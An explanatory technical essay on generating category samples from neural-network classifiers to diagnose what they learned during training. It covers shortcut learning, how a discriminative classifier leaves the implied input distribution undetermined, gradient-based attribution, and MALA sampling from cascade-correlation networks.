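# Using generated category samples to diagnose what a neural network has learned during training

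## What it means to ask a network for examples of a category

A neural network that sorts photographs normally takes in a photograph and outputs a category. Researchers can also pick a category, such as "cow", and search for inputs that the network would classify as a cow, or let the network produce such inputs itself if its design allows. An input obtained in either way is a category sample. Nobandegani and Shultz (2017) suggested in *Converting Cascade-Correlation Neural Nets into Probabilistic Generative Models* that category samples could reveal what a network has learned at different points in its training.

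### Classifiers, training and checkpoints

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. For a neural network, the input is a list of numbers, and each number is one dimension. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 dimensions. The network passes these numbers through successive layers of arithmetic, which use many adjustable numbers called weights, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each category. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 3 for cow, 1 for horse and 0 for sheep become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

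The weights start at random values. During training, a program feeds the network labelled examples, measures how far its probabilities are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network classifies well. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Because the weights determine the network's behaviour, anyone can reload an early checkpoint and examine the network as it was at that point.

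A network trained like this is called a discriminative classifier. It learns p(y|x), the probability of category y given input x, and its training depends only on how well it tells the categories apart. By contrast, p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a category, such as how common a particular kind of picture is among all photographs of cows. A model of p(x|y) has to account for the whole picture, including the grass and sky, and it can produce new examples. It can also be used as a generative classifier through Bayes' rule, which multiplies p(x|y) by how common the category is, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. They added noise to a test image, had the model estimate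 that noise under each category label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error.

Generating images from a category requires more than a discriminative classifier. The classifier gives a probability of "cow" for any list of 150,528 numbers, including lists that no camera would ever record, but it doesn't provide a usable way to tell which lists are plausible. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that discriminative learning picks any feature that separates the categories, without modeling what realistic examples look like. Getting cow pictures out of such a network therefore requires an input prior, which is an assumption about which inputs are plausible before consulting the network. The prior can be a simple rule that treats every pixel value as equally likely, or a second network trained on millions of photographs. In either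 case, some of what appears in the sample will come from the prior.

### Why test accuracy hides the learned rule

Researchers usually measure a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples from the same source as the training data that the network has not seen. Several rules can produce the same accuracy, so the score does not show which one the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy case with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. A network could classify these pictures by shape, number of white pixels or location, and an ordinary test set could not distinguish between these rules. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters varied where the shapes appeared.

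The same can happen with photographs, because animals tend to appear in typical surroundings. Waterbirds is a benchmark of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Li and colleagues trained a standard discriminative classifier on it, which scored 88.8% on ordinary test pictures and 32.2% on its worst combination of bird and background. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the category in the training data but does not define it. According to Li and colleagues, the network fits the typical pictures by their backgrounds early in training. Its error on those pictures then flattens out, which leaves little pressure to learn what the birds look like, and the network ends up memorising the few exceptions. The final accuracy figure does not show the order in which the network learned these things.

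Large modern classifiers still show the effect. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut objects such as trucks and dogs out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. For 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when he pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, mean accuracy was 50.3% when he paired objects and backgrounds at random, and 43.7% with the pairing that a separate group of classifiers had found hardest. The low accuracy on random pairings may have other causes, such as the fixed size of the pasted objects, but both conditions used the same objects and backgrounds, so the 6.6-point gap comes from how they were paired. When the object was removed altogether, all 35 models examined in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) named it from its background more often than the 0.1% expected by chance.

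Learning p(x|y) does not always stop a classifier from relying on backgrounds. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier of Li and colleagues reached 79.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, up from 32.2%. But the diffusion classifier in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) relied on backgrounds more than its comparison model, OpenCLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier scored 81.3% and OpenCLIP 97.1%. The two results do not contradict each other, since they involve different models and images, but they show that we cannot assume a network that can generate cows recognises them by the animal rather than the background.

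All these experiments revealed the problem because somebody already suspected the background and built pictures to test for it. But a network may rely on a cue that nobody has thought of, and category samples can reveal it without anyone having to guess it first. For example, if a sampler is used to generate a waterbird from the Waterbirds classifier and returns an empty lake, the background cue is visible in the sample.

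If the classifier gives a picture of an empty lake a 99% probability of "waterbird", that proves it does not need the bird. A picture with both a bird and a lake proves much less, since either could have produced the score. We should expect a generative model to produce pictures with both, because it has to learn the lakes in its training photographs. As Li and colleagues point out, learning a feature is different from giving it weight in a classification.

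### How a sampler works, in outline

A typical search begins with a random input. The program runs it through the network and calculates, for each number in the input, whether raising or lowering it would bring the output closer to the chosen category. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, but here the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Repeating this until the chosen output is as high as possible is called activation maximisation, and it produces a single input.

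Sampling is meant to produce a representative collection of the inputs a network accepts as members of a category. In Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the program takes random steps through the space of possible inputs, following a rule that makes it visit each region in proportion to its probability. A single extreme example of a cow reveals little about what else the network would accept, whereas a representative collection might show that it also accepts brown patches on grass as cows, and roughly how much of the category they make up.

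### Early attempts to look inside

Researchers were running networks backwards almost as soon as they could train them. In a short history posted to an internet newsgroup, Linden (1992) gave the earliest case as a 1986 paper by R. J. Williams, who had trained a network on English words and their pronunciations and then worked back from its outputs to its inputs. Linden had arrived at the idea independently. In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) computed an input whose output came as close as possible to a chosen target, and recommended the method as a tool for examining networks. They also reported that its main weakness was that many inputs give the same output, and which one the search finds depends on where it starts. By 1995, a network simulator from the University of Stuttgart (1995) included the procedure as a built-in function.

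To generate new melodies, J. P. Lewis (1988), in *Creation By Refinement*, trained a network on thirty five-note figures, each marked as well formed or not, and then adjusted random notes until the network classified them as well formed. Most of the well-formed training figures moved by small steps or simple intervals, and began and ended on a common note. The generated figures followed the first pattern but not the second, and Lewis concluded that the network had learned only the first. This diagnosis from category samples came almost thirty years before the 2017 proposal, and its reasoning holds up reasonably well. The search started from random notes, so the small steps must have come from the network, and each accepted melody with the wrong ending shows that the network did not require the right one.

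Lewis also found that a network can classify meaningless inputs as members of a category. He trained a small network on exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is 1. The training data covered only the four combinations of 0 and 1. When he searched for inputs that the network classified as true, he found nearly the whole diagonal line between the two correct answers, including the meaningless midpoint where both inputs are 0.5. The search was accurate, since the network did respond that way in a region where it had no training examples. Lewis's remedy was to add such inputs to the training set with correct labels and train again.

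In 1991, Lewis made this remedy a routine part of training in *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm*. He repeatedly interrupted training, generated samples from the half-trained network, judged them, and fed them back as new training examples. He saw this as a check on the network's current internal representation that could steer it away from merely memorising its examples, though he called his results to date "unimpressive". Lewis was therefore already drawing conclusions from samples generated during training, but he did not compare samples from successive interruptions to trace how learning had progressed.

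The best-known early example comes from a generative network. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained a network on labeled 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.25% of test digits, compared with 1.4% for the best comparable method. To get a picture of a 3, they held the label "3" fixed and let the top two layers take turns updating each other at random until they settled. A single pass down through the lower layers then produced the image. They titled this section "Looking into the Mind of a Neural Network" and wrote that "mind" was "not intended to be metaphorical". They also listed, as an advantage of generative models, that it is easy to see what the network has learned.

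This network needed no outside prior, since it had learned what digits look like, but the pictures it drew show only part of how it classified digits. According to the University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies*, the network recognised digits through one set of connections, running up from the pixels, and drew them through another, running down. The two sets met only in the top layers, so a fault in the upward connections could make the network misclassify digits without affecting its drawings.

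### The 2017 proposal

Nobandegani and Shultz developed a way to use MCMC to draw samples from cascade-correlation networks, which are discriminative. These networks start with no hidden units (the units between input and output) and add them one at a time as the task requires. Psychologists use them to model how children learn. Nobandegani and Shultz write that sampling could serve to "diagnose what the network knows at various points during training", particularly when the inputs have many dimensions. They add that one can draw samples at any stage of a network's construction, and that the results might suggest hypotheses about how children's imagination develops.

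Nobandegani and Shultz made no further claim about diagnosis, and they did not test this one. Every sample in the paper came from a fully trained network with two inputs. They chose two inputs to make the results visible, but a plot can show such a network's output everywhere at once, so diagnosing it doesn't require samples. They also wrote that the method would extend to other designs, including the convolutional networks used for images, but demonstrated none. The version they published in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society omits the sentence about diagnosis but keeps the remark about sampling at any stage.

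A follow-up by Nobandegani and Shultz (2018), *Example Generation Under Constraints Using Cascade Correlation Neural Nets*, came somewhat closer. It modelled an experiment in which infants watched someone draw balls from a box that held two colours in a 4:1 ratio. Nobandegani and Shultz trained 20 networks to a strict standard to represent six-month-olds and 20 to a loose standard to represent younger infants, then sampled from both groups. The strictly trained networks gave probabilities near 0.8 and 0.2 for the two colours, while the others gave about 0.5 for each. But these were separate networks rather than one network at two points in training, and the difference was already visible in their outputs before any sampling.

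### What the evidence has to settle

Realism is a poor test of whether samples reflect the network. The input prior may supply everything in a realistic picture of a cow except its label, while an unrealistic picture may be perfectly faithful to the network, as Lewis's midpoint was. Better evidence would come from networks whose learned rule the experimenter already knows, perhaps because the experimenter planted it, and from changing the prior or the sampler while keeping the network fixed.

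Samples can be hard to draw when inputs have many dimensions. If each pixel of a 784-pixel digit is either black or white, there are about 10^236 possible images. MCMC is guaranteed to produce samples in the right proportions only in the long run, which may take too long to be practical. Even the digit network of Hinton and colleagues did not always settle within 300 rounds of updating. A sampler that gets stuck will return one kind of cow and leave out the rest, and nobody can tell from the samples alone whether the network lacked the other kinds or the sampler never reached them.

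Samples from two checkpoints can differ for reasons other than learning. If an early checkpoint yields lakes and a later one yields birds, the network may have learned about birds in between, but the difference could also be chance, since even two runs on the same checkpoint can differ. Training can also make a network more confident without changing the features it uses. The same sampler settings would then push harder towards the category at the later checkpoint and produce cleaner pictures. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter would need several runs at each checkpoint, some control for confidence, and a separate measure of what the network could do at that point in training, such as its accuracy on birds pasted over the wrong background.

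## The category distribution a classifier implies

Generating examples of a category requires choosing a distribution to sample from. A discriminative classifier supplies p(y|x), but the sampler needs p(x|y). Researchers have used three methods to get from one to the other. Each gives an implied category distribution, which is a distribution over inputs assigned to a category based on the network's outputs. The three distributions can differ greatly for the same network.

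### Three definitions

**Distance from the target output.** Nobandegani and Shultz measure how far the network's output is from a perfect answer. Their networks have outputs between −0.5 and +0.5. The target L for a category is +0.5 on that category's output and −0.5 on all the others. They define

p(x|y) = exp(−β ‖L − f(x)‖²) / Z

where f(x) is the list of outputs, ‖L − f(x)‖² adds up the squared gaps between outputs and target, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities total one. The sampler never has to calculate Z, because it only compares one input with another.

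The experimenter chooses the sharpness, β. With a single output, the squared gap runs from 0 to 1, so the best input is at most e^β times as probable as the worst. This maximum ratio is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 10. Even a ratio of 22,000 may be too small if the category is rare. Suppose a network gives the perfect output on one millionth of all inputs and the worst possible output on the rest. At β = 10, only about 2% of the samples would belong to the category.

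The formula has no term for how plausible an input is, so it treats every input in the allowed range as equally plausible beforehand. The range also has to be finite, because no input's relative density falls below e^−β and the total over an unlimited range would be infinite.

**Tilting by the logit.** Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from a reference distribution q(x), the same for every category, and multiplied it by the exponential of the category's logit f_y(x):

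p(x|y) = exp(f_y(x)) q(x) / Z_y

Raising the logit by 1 makes an input e times as probable relative to the reference distribution q. Sample images were drawn for the categories of AlexNet, an image classifier, using Gaussian white noise as q, so every pixel varies independently around zero under the reference. The definition assumes that a category's logits can be compared across inputs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the softmax only compares the logits of different categories at the same input.

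**Bayes' rule.** The remaining definition is a theorem of probability:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

The experimenter has to state the input prior, p(x), explicitly. The overall frequency of each category, p(y), is the average of the classifier's p(y|x) over that prior. If the classifier and the prior are both correct, p(y) is too.

Tilting is Bayes' rule with a hidden prior. Let S(x) be the sum of the exponentiated logits at x. The softmax gives p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / S(x), so exp(f_y(x)) = p(y|x) S(x), and the tilted density is proportional to p(y|x) q(x) S(x). The hidden prior is therefore q(x) S(x), up to a constant. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used S(x) as a model of the input density and added a second training objective to make that model accurate.

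### Why training does not fix the distribution

Take any function c(x) and add its value at each input to every logit at that input. The new probability of category y is

exp(f_y(x) + c(x)) / Σ exp(f_k(x) + c(x)) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_k(x))

because the factor exp(c(x)) appears in every term and cancels. All class probabilities stay the same at all inputs. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it stays the same too, and no amount of labelled data can favour one set of logits over the other.

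Adding the same function c(x) to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged but multiplies the tilted density by exp(c(x)). A suitable c(x) can therefore turn the implied distribution of any single category into any positive density. For cows, the choice c(x) = log g(x) − log q(x) − f_cow(x) gives the density g(x). Two networks could then assign the same probabilities to every picture, even though one implies that typical cows look like photographs of cows and the other implies that they look like television static. Dai and colleagues noted this ambiguity, observing that a change in the reference distribution can cancel a common change in the logits.

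The same conclusion holds without logits. For any positive input density r(x), the product r(x) p(y|x) is a joint distribution of inputs and categories whose conditional probabilities are the original p(y|x). The classifier fits all of these joint distributions equally well.

A correct classifier determines how the categories compare with each other. By Bayes' rule, the density of an input among cows divided by its density among horses equals p(cow|x) / p(horse|x), times a constant. We can therefore use the classifier to find that a picture is a thousand times more typical of cows than of horses, but not whether such pictures are common among cows. Nobandegani and Shultz's definition avoids the ambiguity in the logits because it uses only the final outputs, which training does determine. However, it has to assume a flat prior over the allowed range.

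### A perfect classifier with the wrong samples

A case with one input shows how much this matters. Let two equally common categories follow normal distributions with variance 1, category 0 centred at −1 and category 1 at +1. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²) / 2 = 2x, so the correct classifier is

p(y=1|x) = sigmoid(2x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

Suppose a network has learned exactly this function. With the true p(x), Bayes' rule returns the original normal distribution, and samples of category 1 have a mean of 1. With a flat prior on [−10, 10], the density is proportional to sigmoid(2x), which is close to 1 for nearly all positive x and close to 0 for nearly all negative x, so the mean is about 4.96. About 60% of these samples lie above 4, compared with about 1 in 740 samples from the true category.

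The classifier is perfect in both cases. An input of 9 would almost certainly belong to category 1, so the network correctly gives that category a probability near 1. Such inputs hardly ever occur, but p(y|x) does not contain information about how often an input occurs.

The table gives the mean of category 1 under further choices, all with the same class probabilities. For the distance definition, the network has one output, p(y=1|x) − 0.5, which minimises squared error. For tilting, the logits are x for category 1 and −x for category 0, so their difference is 2x, as required.

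| Definition | What the experimenter adds | Mean of category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | True p(x) | 1 |
| Bayes' rule | Flat prior on [−10, 10] | 4.96 |
| Bayes' rule | Flat prior on [−100, 100] | 50 |
| Distance from target | Range [−10, 10], β = 1 | 2.3 |
| Distance from target | Range [−10, 10], β = 10 | 5.3 |
| Tilting | Flat reference on [−10, 10] | 9 |
| Tilting | Normal reference, standard deviation 1 | 1 |
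| Tilting | Normal reference, standard deviation 10 | 100 |

The mean at β = 1 is only 2.3 because about 29% of the samples fall below zero, on the wrong side of the boundary, so the low value is not evidence of accuracy. Tilting with a reference standard deviation of 1 gives the right answer because that reference happens to supply the missing factor, exp(−x²/2), not because of anything in the network. With a standard deviation of 10, the value Dai and colleagues used for image networks, the mean moves to 100.

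Every row still has a positive mean and so correctly shows that category 1 lies to the right of category 0. A diagnosis that needs only the direction in which the categories differ may therefore be reliable, but a diagnosis of what a typical member looks like depends on the prior.

### The trouble for gradient explanations

The same freedom affects a popular way of explaining classifiers. To find which pixels mattered in a decision, researchers often calculate the gradient of a logit, which measures how much the logit would change if each pixel changed slightly, and display the large values as a heat map. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding c(x) to every logit adds the gradient of c(x) to every heat map. The map can therefore take any form without changing how the network classifies.

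Heat maps from ordinary networks nevertheless tend to look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the implied density exp(f_y(x)) might happen to be close to the true p(x|y), in which case the gradients would follow the real structure of the category. To test whether this match improves heat maps, they deliberately strengthened or weakened it.

They used score matching, which trains a model so that the gradient of its log density matches that of the data. This does not require computing Z, because Z does not vary with the input and so its gradient is zero. They added a term to the training loss that penalises steep logits at the training images and rewards logits that fall when noise is added, so that the logits form gentle peaks at real images. They also trained one network with "anti-score-matching", which rewards logits that curve upwards around real images, and another with only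 the penalty on steepness.

All four networks had 18 layers and were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Srinivas and Fleuret then generated images by activation maximisation on the logits and used a separately trained classifier to label them.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images named as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
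| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on steep logits | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

None of the generated images looked realistic. The networks' accuracies differ by less than 6 points while the scores of their samples differ by more than 60, so poor samples are weak evidence of a poor classifier. But the experiment does not isolate c(x), because retraining also changed the class probabilities. The simple steepness penalty beat score matching, and its success surprised Srinivas and Fleuret, who did not explain it.

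The heat maps followed the same pattern. Gradients from the score-matched and steepness-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels the ordinary network did not need. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a network's gradients explain that network in particular.

Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that activation maximisation on a logit explores the implied density and may reveal little about how the network distinguishes categories. This is slightly overstated, because the logit includes log p(y|x), which must account for some of what appears in the image. Maximising log p(y|x) instead would remove the ambiguity, but the search would then need an explicit prior to keep it near plausible inputs.

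### Does gradient descent choose a natural solution?

The proof shows that equivalent sets of logits give the same training loss. But training does not arrive at one of these sets at random, and it might tend to produce logits that track the density of the data. If so, tilting would work better in practice than the theory guarantees.

Gradient descent is biased toward some solutions over others. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies logistic regression on categories that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Many such boundaries exist, and gradient descent gradually approaches the one with the widest margin between the categories. But this bias concerns the boundary, which is already part of p(y|x), so it does not supply the bias about c(x) that the reply requires.

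The answer for c(x) is fairly exact, and it counts against the reply. The last layer of a typical classifier takes features calculated by the earlier layers and multiplies each by one weight per category. Adding the same number to all the weights attached to a feature moves every logit by the same amount, so the loss does not change. The gradients for those weights therefore sum to zero, and gradient descent leaves the sum of the weights at its random initial value.

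Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, also showed that the sum shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt) under weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Here λ is the strength of the decay and t is the number of steps times the step size. The formula doesn't depend on the data or the task. They trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on a reduced version of ImageNet, and the measured sums matched the formula almost perfectly. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that for a softmax layer, in the limit of very small steps, these sums are the only independent quantities that gradient descent conserves regardless of the data.

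With weight decay, the average logit at each input tends towards zero, assuming the features do not grow to compensate. In the example of the two normals, this selects exactly the logits x and −x. This selection from infinitely many solutions does not depend on where the data lie. With a flat reference, the hidden prior is e^x + e^(−x), which is lowest at zero, where the true density is highest.

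Once the average logit is zero, each logit equals log p(y|x) minus the average log probability across all categories. The logits then contain no information beyond the class probabilities. They could still reflect density indirectly, for instance if the network were less confident about unusual inputs.

The decay can be slow enough to affect comparisons between checkpoints. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, about 90% of the initial sum remains after 10,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. Tilted samples from an early checkpoint may therefore reflect the random starting weights more than samples from a later one do, and this difference could be mistaken for learning.

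These results apply to plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately, so steps that would have cancelled may no longer cancel. Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified Adam on two-layer linear networks and found no conserved quantities except in the smallest case. The average logit may drift under Adam, but this result gives no reason to expect it to drift towards the density of the data.

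### Signs of density in real networks

Some evidence comes from attempts to use classifiers to detect inputs unlike their training data. A simple method uses the largest class probability, on the theory that the network will be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Another uses the energy score, log S(x), which should be high for familiar inputs if the logits reflect density. Adding c(x) to every logit changes the energy score but not the class probabilities.

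Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, compared the energy score with the largest probability on a network trained on ImageNet. They measured how often a familiar picture scores higher than an unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50%. For unfamiliar pictures far from the training data, such as textures, the energy score reached 89.9% and the largest probability 85.3%. For those closer to the training data, the results were nearly equal, at 79.7% and 80.0%.

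The energy score's advantage on distant pictures need not come from c(x). The energy score uses every logit, whereas the largest probability describes only one category, and if the average logit is zero, the energy score is a function of the class probabilities. The advantage also depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared scores of this kind on three image classifiers and found that the best way of combining the logits differed among them. According to *TriScore* (2026), some categories also receive systematically larger logits whatever the input, which distorts the energy score. A fixed offset like this does not affect sampling from a single category, because Z_y absorbs it, but it does distort the hidden prior S(x).

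More direct evidence is unfavourable for ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret found that their ordinarily trained network gave noisy versions of images a higher density than the real images. A follow-up by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared classifiers' gradients with those of diffusion models, which learn the gradient of the log density of images. Gradients from robust classifiers, which are trained to keep their outputs steady under small changes to the input, looked similar to those of diffusion models, but gradients from standard classifiers did not.

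Even the robust networks probably match only part of the density. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the gradients of a perfect classifier involve only the parts of an image that carry information about the category. If meadows were equally common behind cows and horses, a perfect classifier's gradients would contain nothing about meadows, even if meadows were typical of cow pictures. The proof assumes that an image divides cleanly into informative and uninformative pixels, which is not always possible.

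*On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (Seo, Lee and Kwak, 2021) shows that the weights of a classifier's last layer imply a distribution for the features feeding into it. The paper plots these features for a small network trained on handwritten digits. The features fitted the implied distributions poorly early in training and well later. But these are distributions over features rather than images, and this network had only two features. Many different images can produce the same features, and the last layer cannot show which of those images are realistic.

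### How to find out

One check that requires no new training is to calculate the energy score from the raw logits and again after subtracting the average logit at each input. If the raw-logit score is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, c(x) contains information about density that the class probabilities lack.

A stronger test would change the input density while keeping the correct classifier the same. One could train some networks on inputs drawn from the two normal distributions and others on inputs spread evenly over [−10, 10], assigning each input to category 1 with probability sigmoid(2x) in both cases. If training makes the logits reflect input density, S(x) should fall on either side of zero in the first group and stay flat in the second. If the conservation argument is right, S(x) should rise on either side of zero in both groups, at least where the networks had enough data to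 learn the classifier. Repeating the test from many random initializations would show whether any agreement with the true density was luck.

The ambiguity can also be removed during training. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds a category of noise with a known distribution. For an ideal classifier and evenly spread noise, the logit of a real category minus the logit of the noise category equals log p(x|y) plus a constant, because the common function c(x) cancels. With the two normals, the difference would be −(x − 1)²/2 plus a constant, and sampling from it would give the correct mean of 1.

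This is harder with photographs, because a network can distinguish them from random noise by crude cues such as smoothness and may never learn the finer differences in density. The method also doesn't work on an ordinary checkpoint without further training to add the noise category, and that training would change the network being examined.

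## Small networks whose whole input space can be seen

Nobandegani and Shultz's 2017 experiments used cascade-correlation networks with two inputs, so readers can check the sampler's results against a plot of the network's output. The plots show whether the samples match the chosen distribution, but not whether that distribution was a good choice.

### Networks that grow one unit at a time

Fahlman and Lebiere, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced this type of network in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*. At first, its inputs connect directly to its outputs. The program trains these connections until the error stops falling. If the error is still too high, it prepares a pool of candidate hidden units, which receive all the inputs but do not yet affect the output. It adjusts each candidate's incoming weights to maximise

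S = Σ_o | Σ_p (V_p − V̄)(E_{p,o} − Ē_o) |

where V_p is the candidate's activity on training example p, E_{p,o} is the network's remaining error on that example at output o, and the bars denote averages over all examples. S is large when the candidate's activity rises and falls with the error, or does the exact opposite. Either way, the output can use the unit to cancel some of the error. The program installs the best candidate, freezes its incoming weights permanently, retrains all the weights leading to the output, and repeats the cycle. Each new unit also receives the activity of all the earlier ones, so it forms a layer of its own.

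This gives the network natural checkpoints. From one checkpoint to the next, the only changes are one new hidden unit and a new set of output weights, so a change in the samples has few possible causes. In most networks, every weight can change between checkpoints. A network that ends with six hidden units has seven checkpoints, including the one before the first unit is added.

### How MALA draws a sample

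Nobandegani and Shultz used a form of MCMC called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). From the current input x, it proposes a new one:

x* = x + τ ∇log π(x) + √(2τ) ξ

Here π is the distribution to sample from, ξ is a fresh list of standard normal random numbers, and τ is the step size. Nobandegani and Shultz used the distance-from-target definition of π. For a network with one output, the gradient term is then 2βτ(L − f(x))∇f(x), which moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to the target. This term is zero where the output is flat, even if the output there is wrong, so only the noise moves the sampler. Unlike activation maximisation, the sampler does not settle on a single best input, because the noise keeps it moving.

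The sampler accepts the proposal with probability

min{1, π(x*) q(x|x*) / (π(x) q(x*|x))}

where q(x*|x) is the density with which it proposes x* from x. If it rejects the proposal, it stays where it is and counts the current input again. Suppose that β is 10, the target is +0.5, and the output is −0.3 at the current input and +0.1 at the proposed one. The squared gaps are 0.64 and 0.16, so the proposed input is e^4.8, or about 120 times, as probable as the current one. The q terms correct for the gradient, which makes some moves easier to propose than their reverses. With this correction, moves from x to x* are as frequent in the long run as moves from x* to x, and this balance keeps the share of samples in each region equal to its probability.

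The constant Z is a factor in both π(x*) and π(x), so it cancels in the acceptance test. It also disappears from the proposal, because log Z is the same for every input and so has zero gradient.

The sharpness β changes the distribution being sampled, so it affects the samples however long the sampler runs. The step size τ only changes how the sampler moves. Any τ gives the same distribution in the long run, but a poor value can make the sampler take impractically long to reach it.

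### Exclusive-or and the two spirals

The first task in the 2017 paper was a continuous version of exclusive-or. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 and is positive if exactly one of them is above 0.5, so the positive inputs fill two opposite quadrants of a square. Nobandegani and Shultz trained a network on a grid of 100 points, and the network ended with six hidden layers. They then drew 2,000 samples from the positive category at each of three settings. The proceedings version gives the acceptance rates.

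| Step size τ | Sharpness β | Typical noise per direction | Proposals accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 1 | 0.01 | 99.55% | Very slow exploration |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.1 | 75.25% | Good exploration, but many samples in the wrong quadrants |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.1 | 57.85% | Nearly all samples in the right quadrants, spread almost evenly |

The worst sampler had the highest acceptance rate because its steps were so short that the output hardly changed from one to the next. A random walk of 2,000 steps of 0.01 typically ends about 0.45 from its start along each axis, less than half the width of the square. The same number of steps of 0.1 could cross the square several times.

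The second setting failed because of the distribution, so a longer run would not have helped. Even a perfect network, with an output of exactly +0.5 in the positive quadrants and −0.5 elsewhere, would yield only 73% of samples in the positive quadrants at β = 1, compared with more than 99.9% at β = 10. An experimenter who saw only the β = 1 samples might conclude that the network had learned the task badly.

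The second task was to separate two interlocking spirals that each wind three times around the centre of a square. Nobandegani and Shultz trained on 194 points and obtained a network with 14 hidden layers. They used β = 20 and τ = 0.7 and drew 15,000 samples for each spiral, accepting 40.69% of proposals for one and 40.28% for the other. The samples again followed the regions that the network assigned to each category. The large step size probably helped, because typical noise of 1.2 units in each direction could carry the sampler over the wrong spiral, so it didn't have to follow the right one all the way round. Neighbouring arms of the two spirals are only about one unit apart, in a square 13 units wide.

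Nobandegani and Shultz kept every sample from each run, even though early samples can reflect the starting point. They took the good results as evidence that MALA reduces the need to discard early samples. But they tested only one network per task and judged the spread of samples by eye, without counting how many fell in each region. Their results are reasonable evidence that the sampler works on these networks, but weak evidence for a general claim about early samples.

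Accurate samples should also reproduce a network's mistakes. Fahlman and Lebiere plotted the output of a spiral network with 12 hidden units that classified all 194 training points correctly. The output followed the spirals smoothly for about the first one and a half turns, then became lumpy further out, where the training points were more widely spaced. These lumps can't be detected from the training score. Accurate samples would show them, but they are already visible in the plot.

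### Adding constraints

In 2018, Nobandegani and Shultz extended the method so that an experimenter could ask for members of a category that also satisfy some other condition. They changed the distribution to

p(x|y) ∝ exp(−β{‖L − f(x)‖² + γφ(x)})

where φ(x) measures how badly an input violates the condition and γ sets how much violations count. On the exclusive-or network, they asked for positive examples on a wavy curve across the square. With β = 1, raising γ pulled the samples onto the curve but let them stray into the negative quadrants. With β = 15, the samples stayed closer to both the curve and the positive quadrants. They could also enforce a condition exactly by giving every violation a probability of zero.

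The condition acts as an input prior. The network had never learned anything about wavy curves, so the curve in the samples came entirely from φ. The network determined which parts of the curve the samples filled. This makes constraints useful for narrow questions, such as which inputs with a first number of 0.3 the network accepts. The sharpness β multiplies φ as well, so raising β also strengthens the prior unless the experimenter lowers γ to compensate.

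### The infant simulations

The infant simulation in the 2018 paper followed an experiment by Denison, Reed and Xu (2012), reported in *The emergence of probabilistic reasoning in very young infants*. Six-month-olds looked longer when most of the balls drawn from a box were of its rarer colour, but infants of four and a half months did not. Nobandegani and Shultz represented both ages with a variant of cascade-correlation that can place new units side by side. The two groups of networks differed only in their score threshold, the largest distance from the target that still counts as correct. Networks representing the older infants had a threshold of 0.4 and developed three hidden units, while those representing the younger infants had a threshold of 0.6 and developed none.

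The targets were 0 and 1, so an output of 0.5 is within 0.6 of both. Under the looser threshold, every answer can therefore count as correct without the network learning anything, and the outputs did stay near 0.5. Under the stricter threshold, 0.5 counts as wrong and training continues. Nobandegani and Shultz used the network's error as a measure of surprise, and only the strictly trained networks had a much larger error on the unlikely samples.

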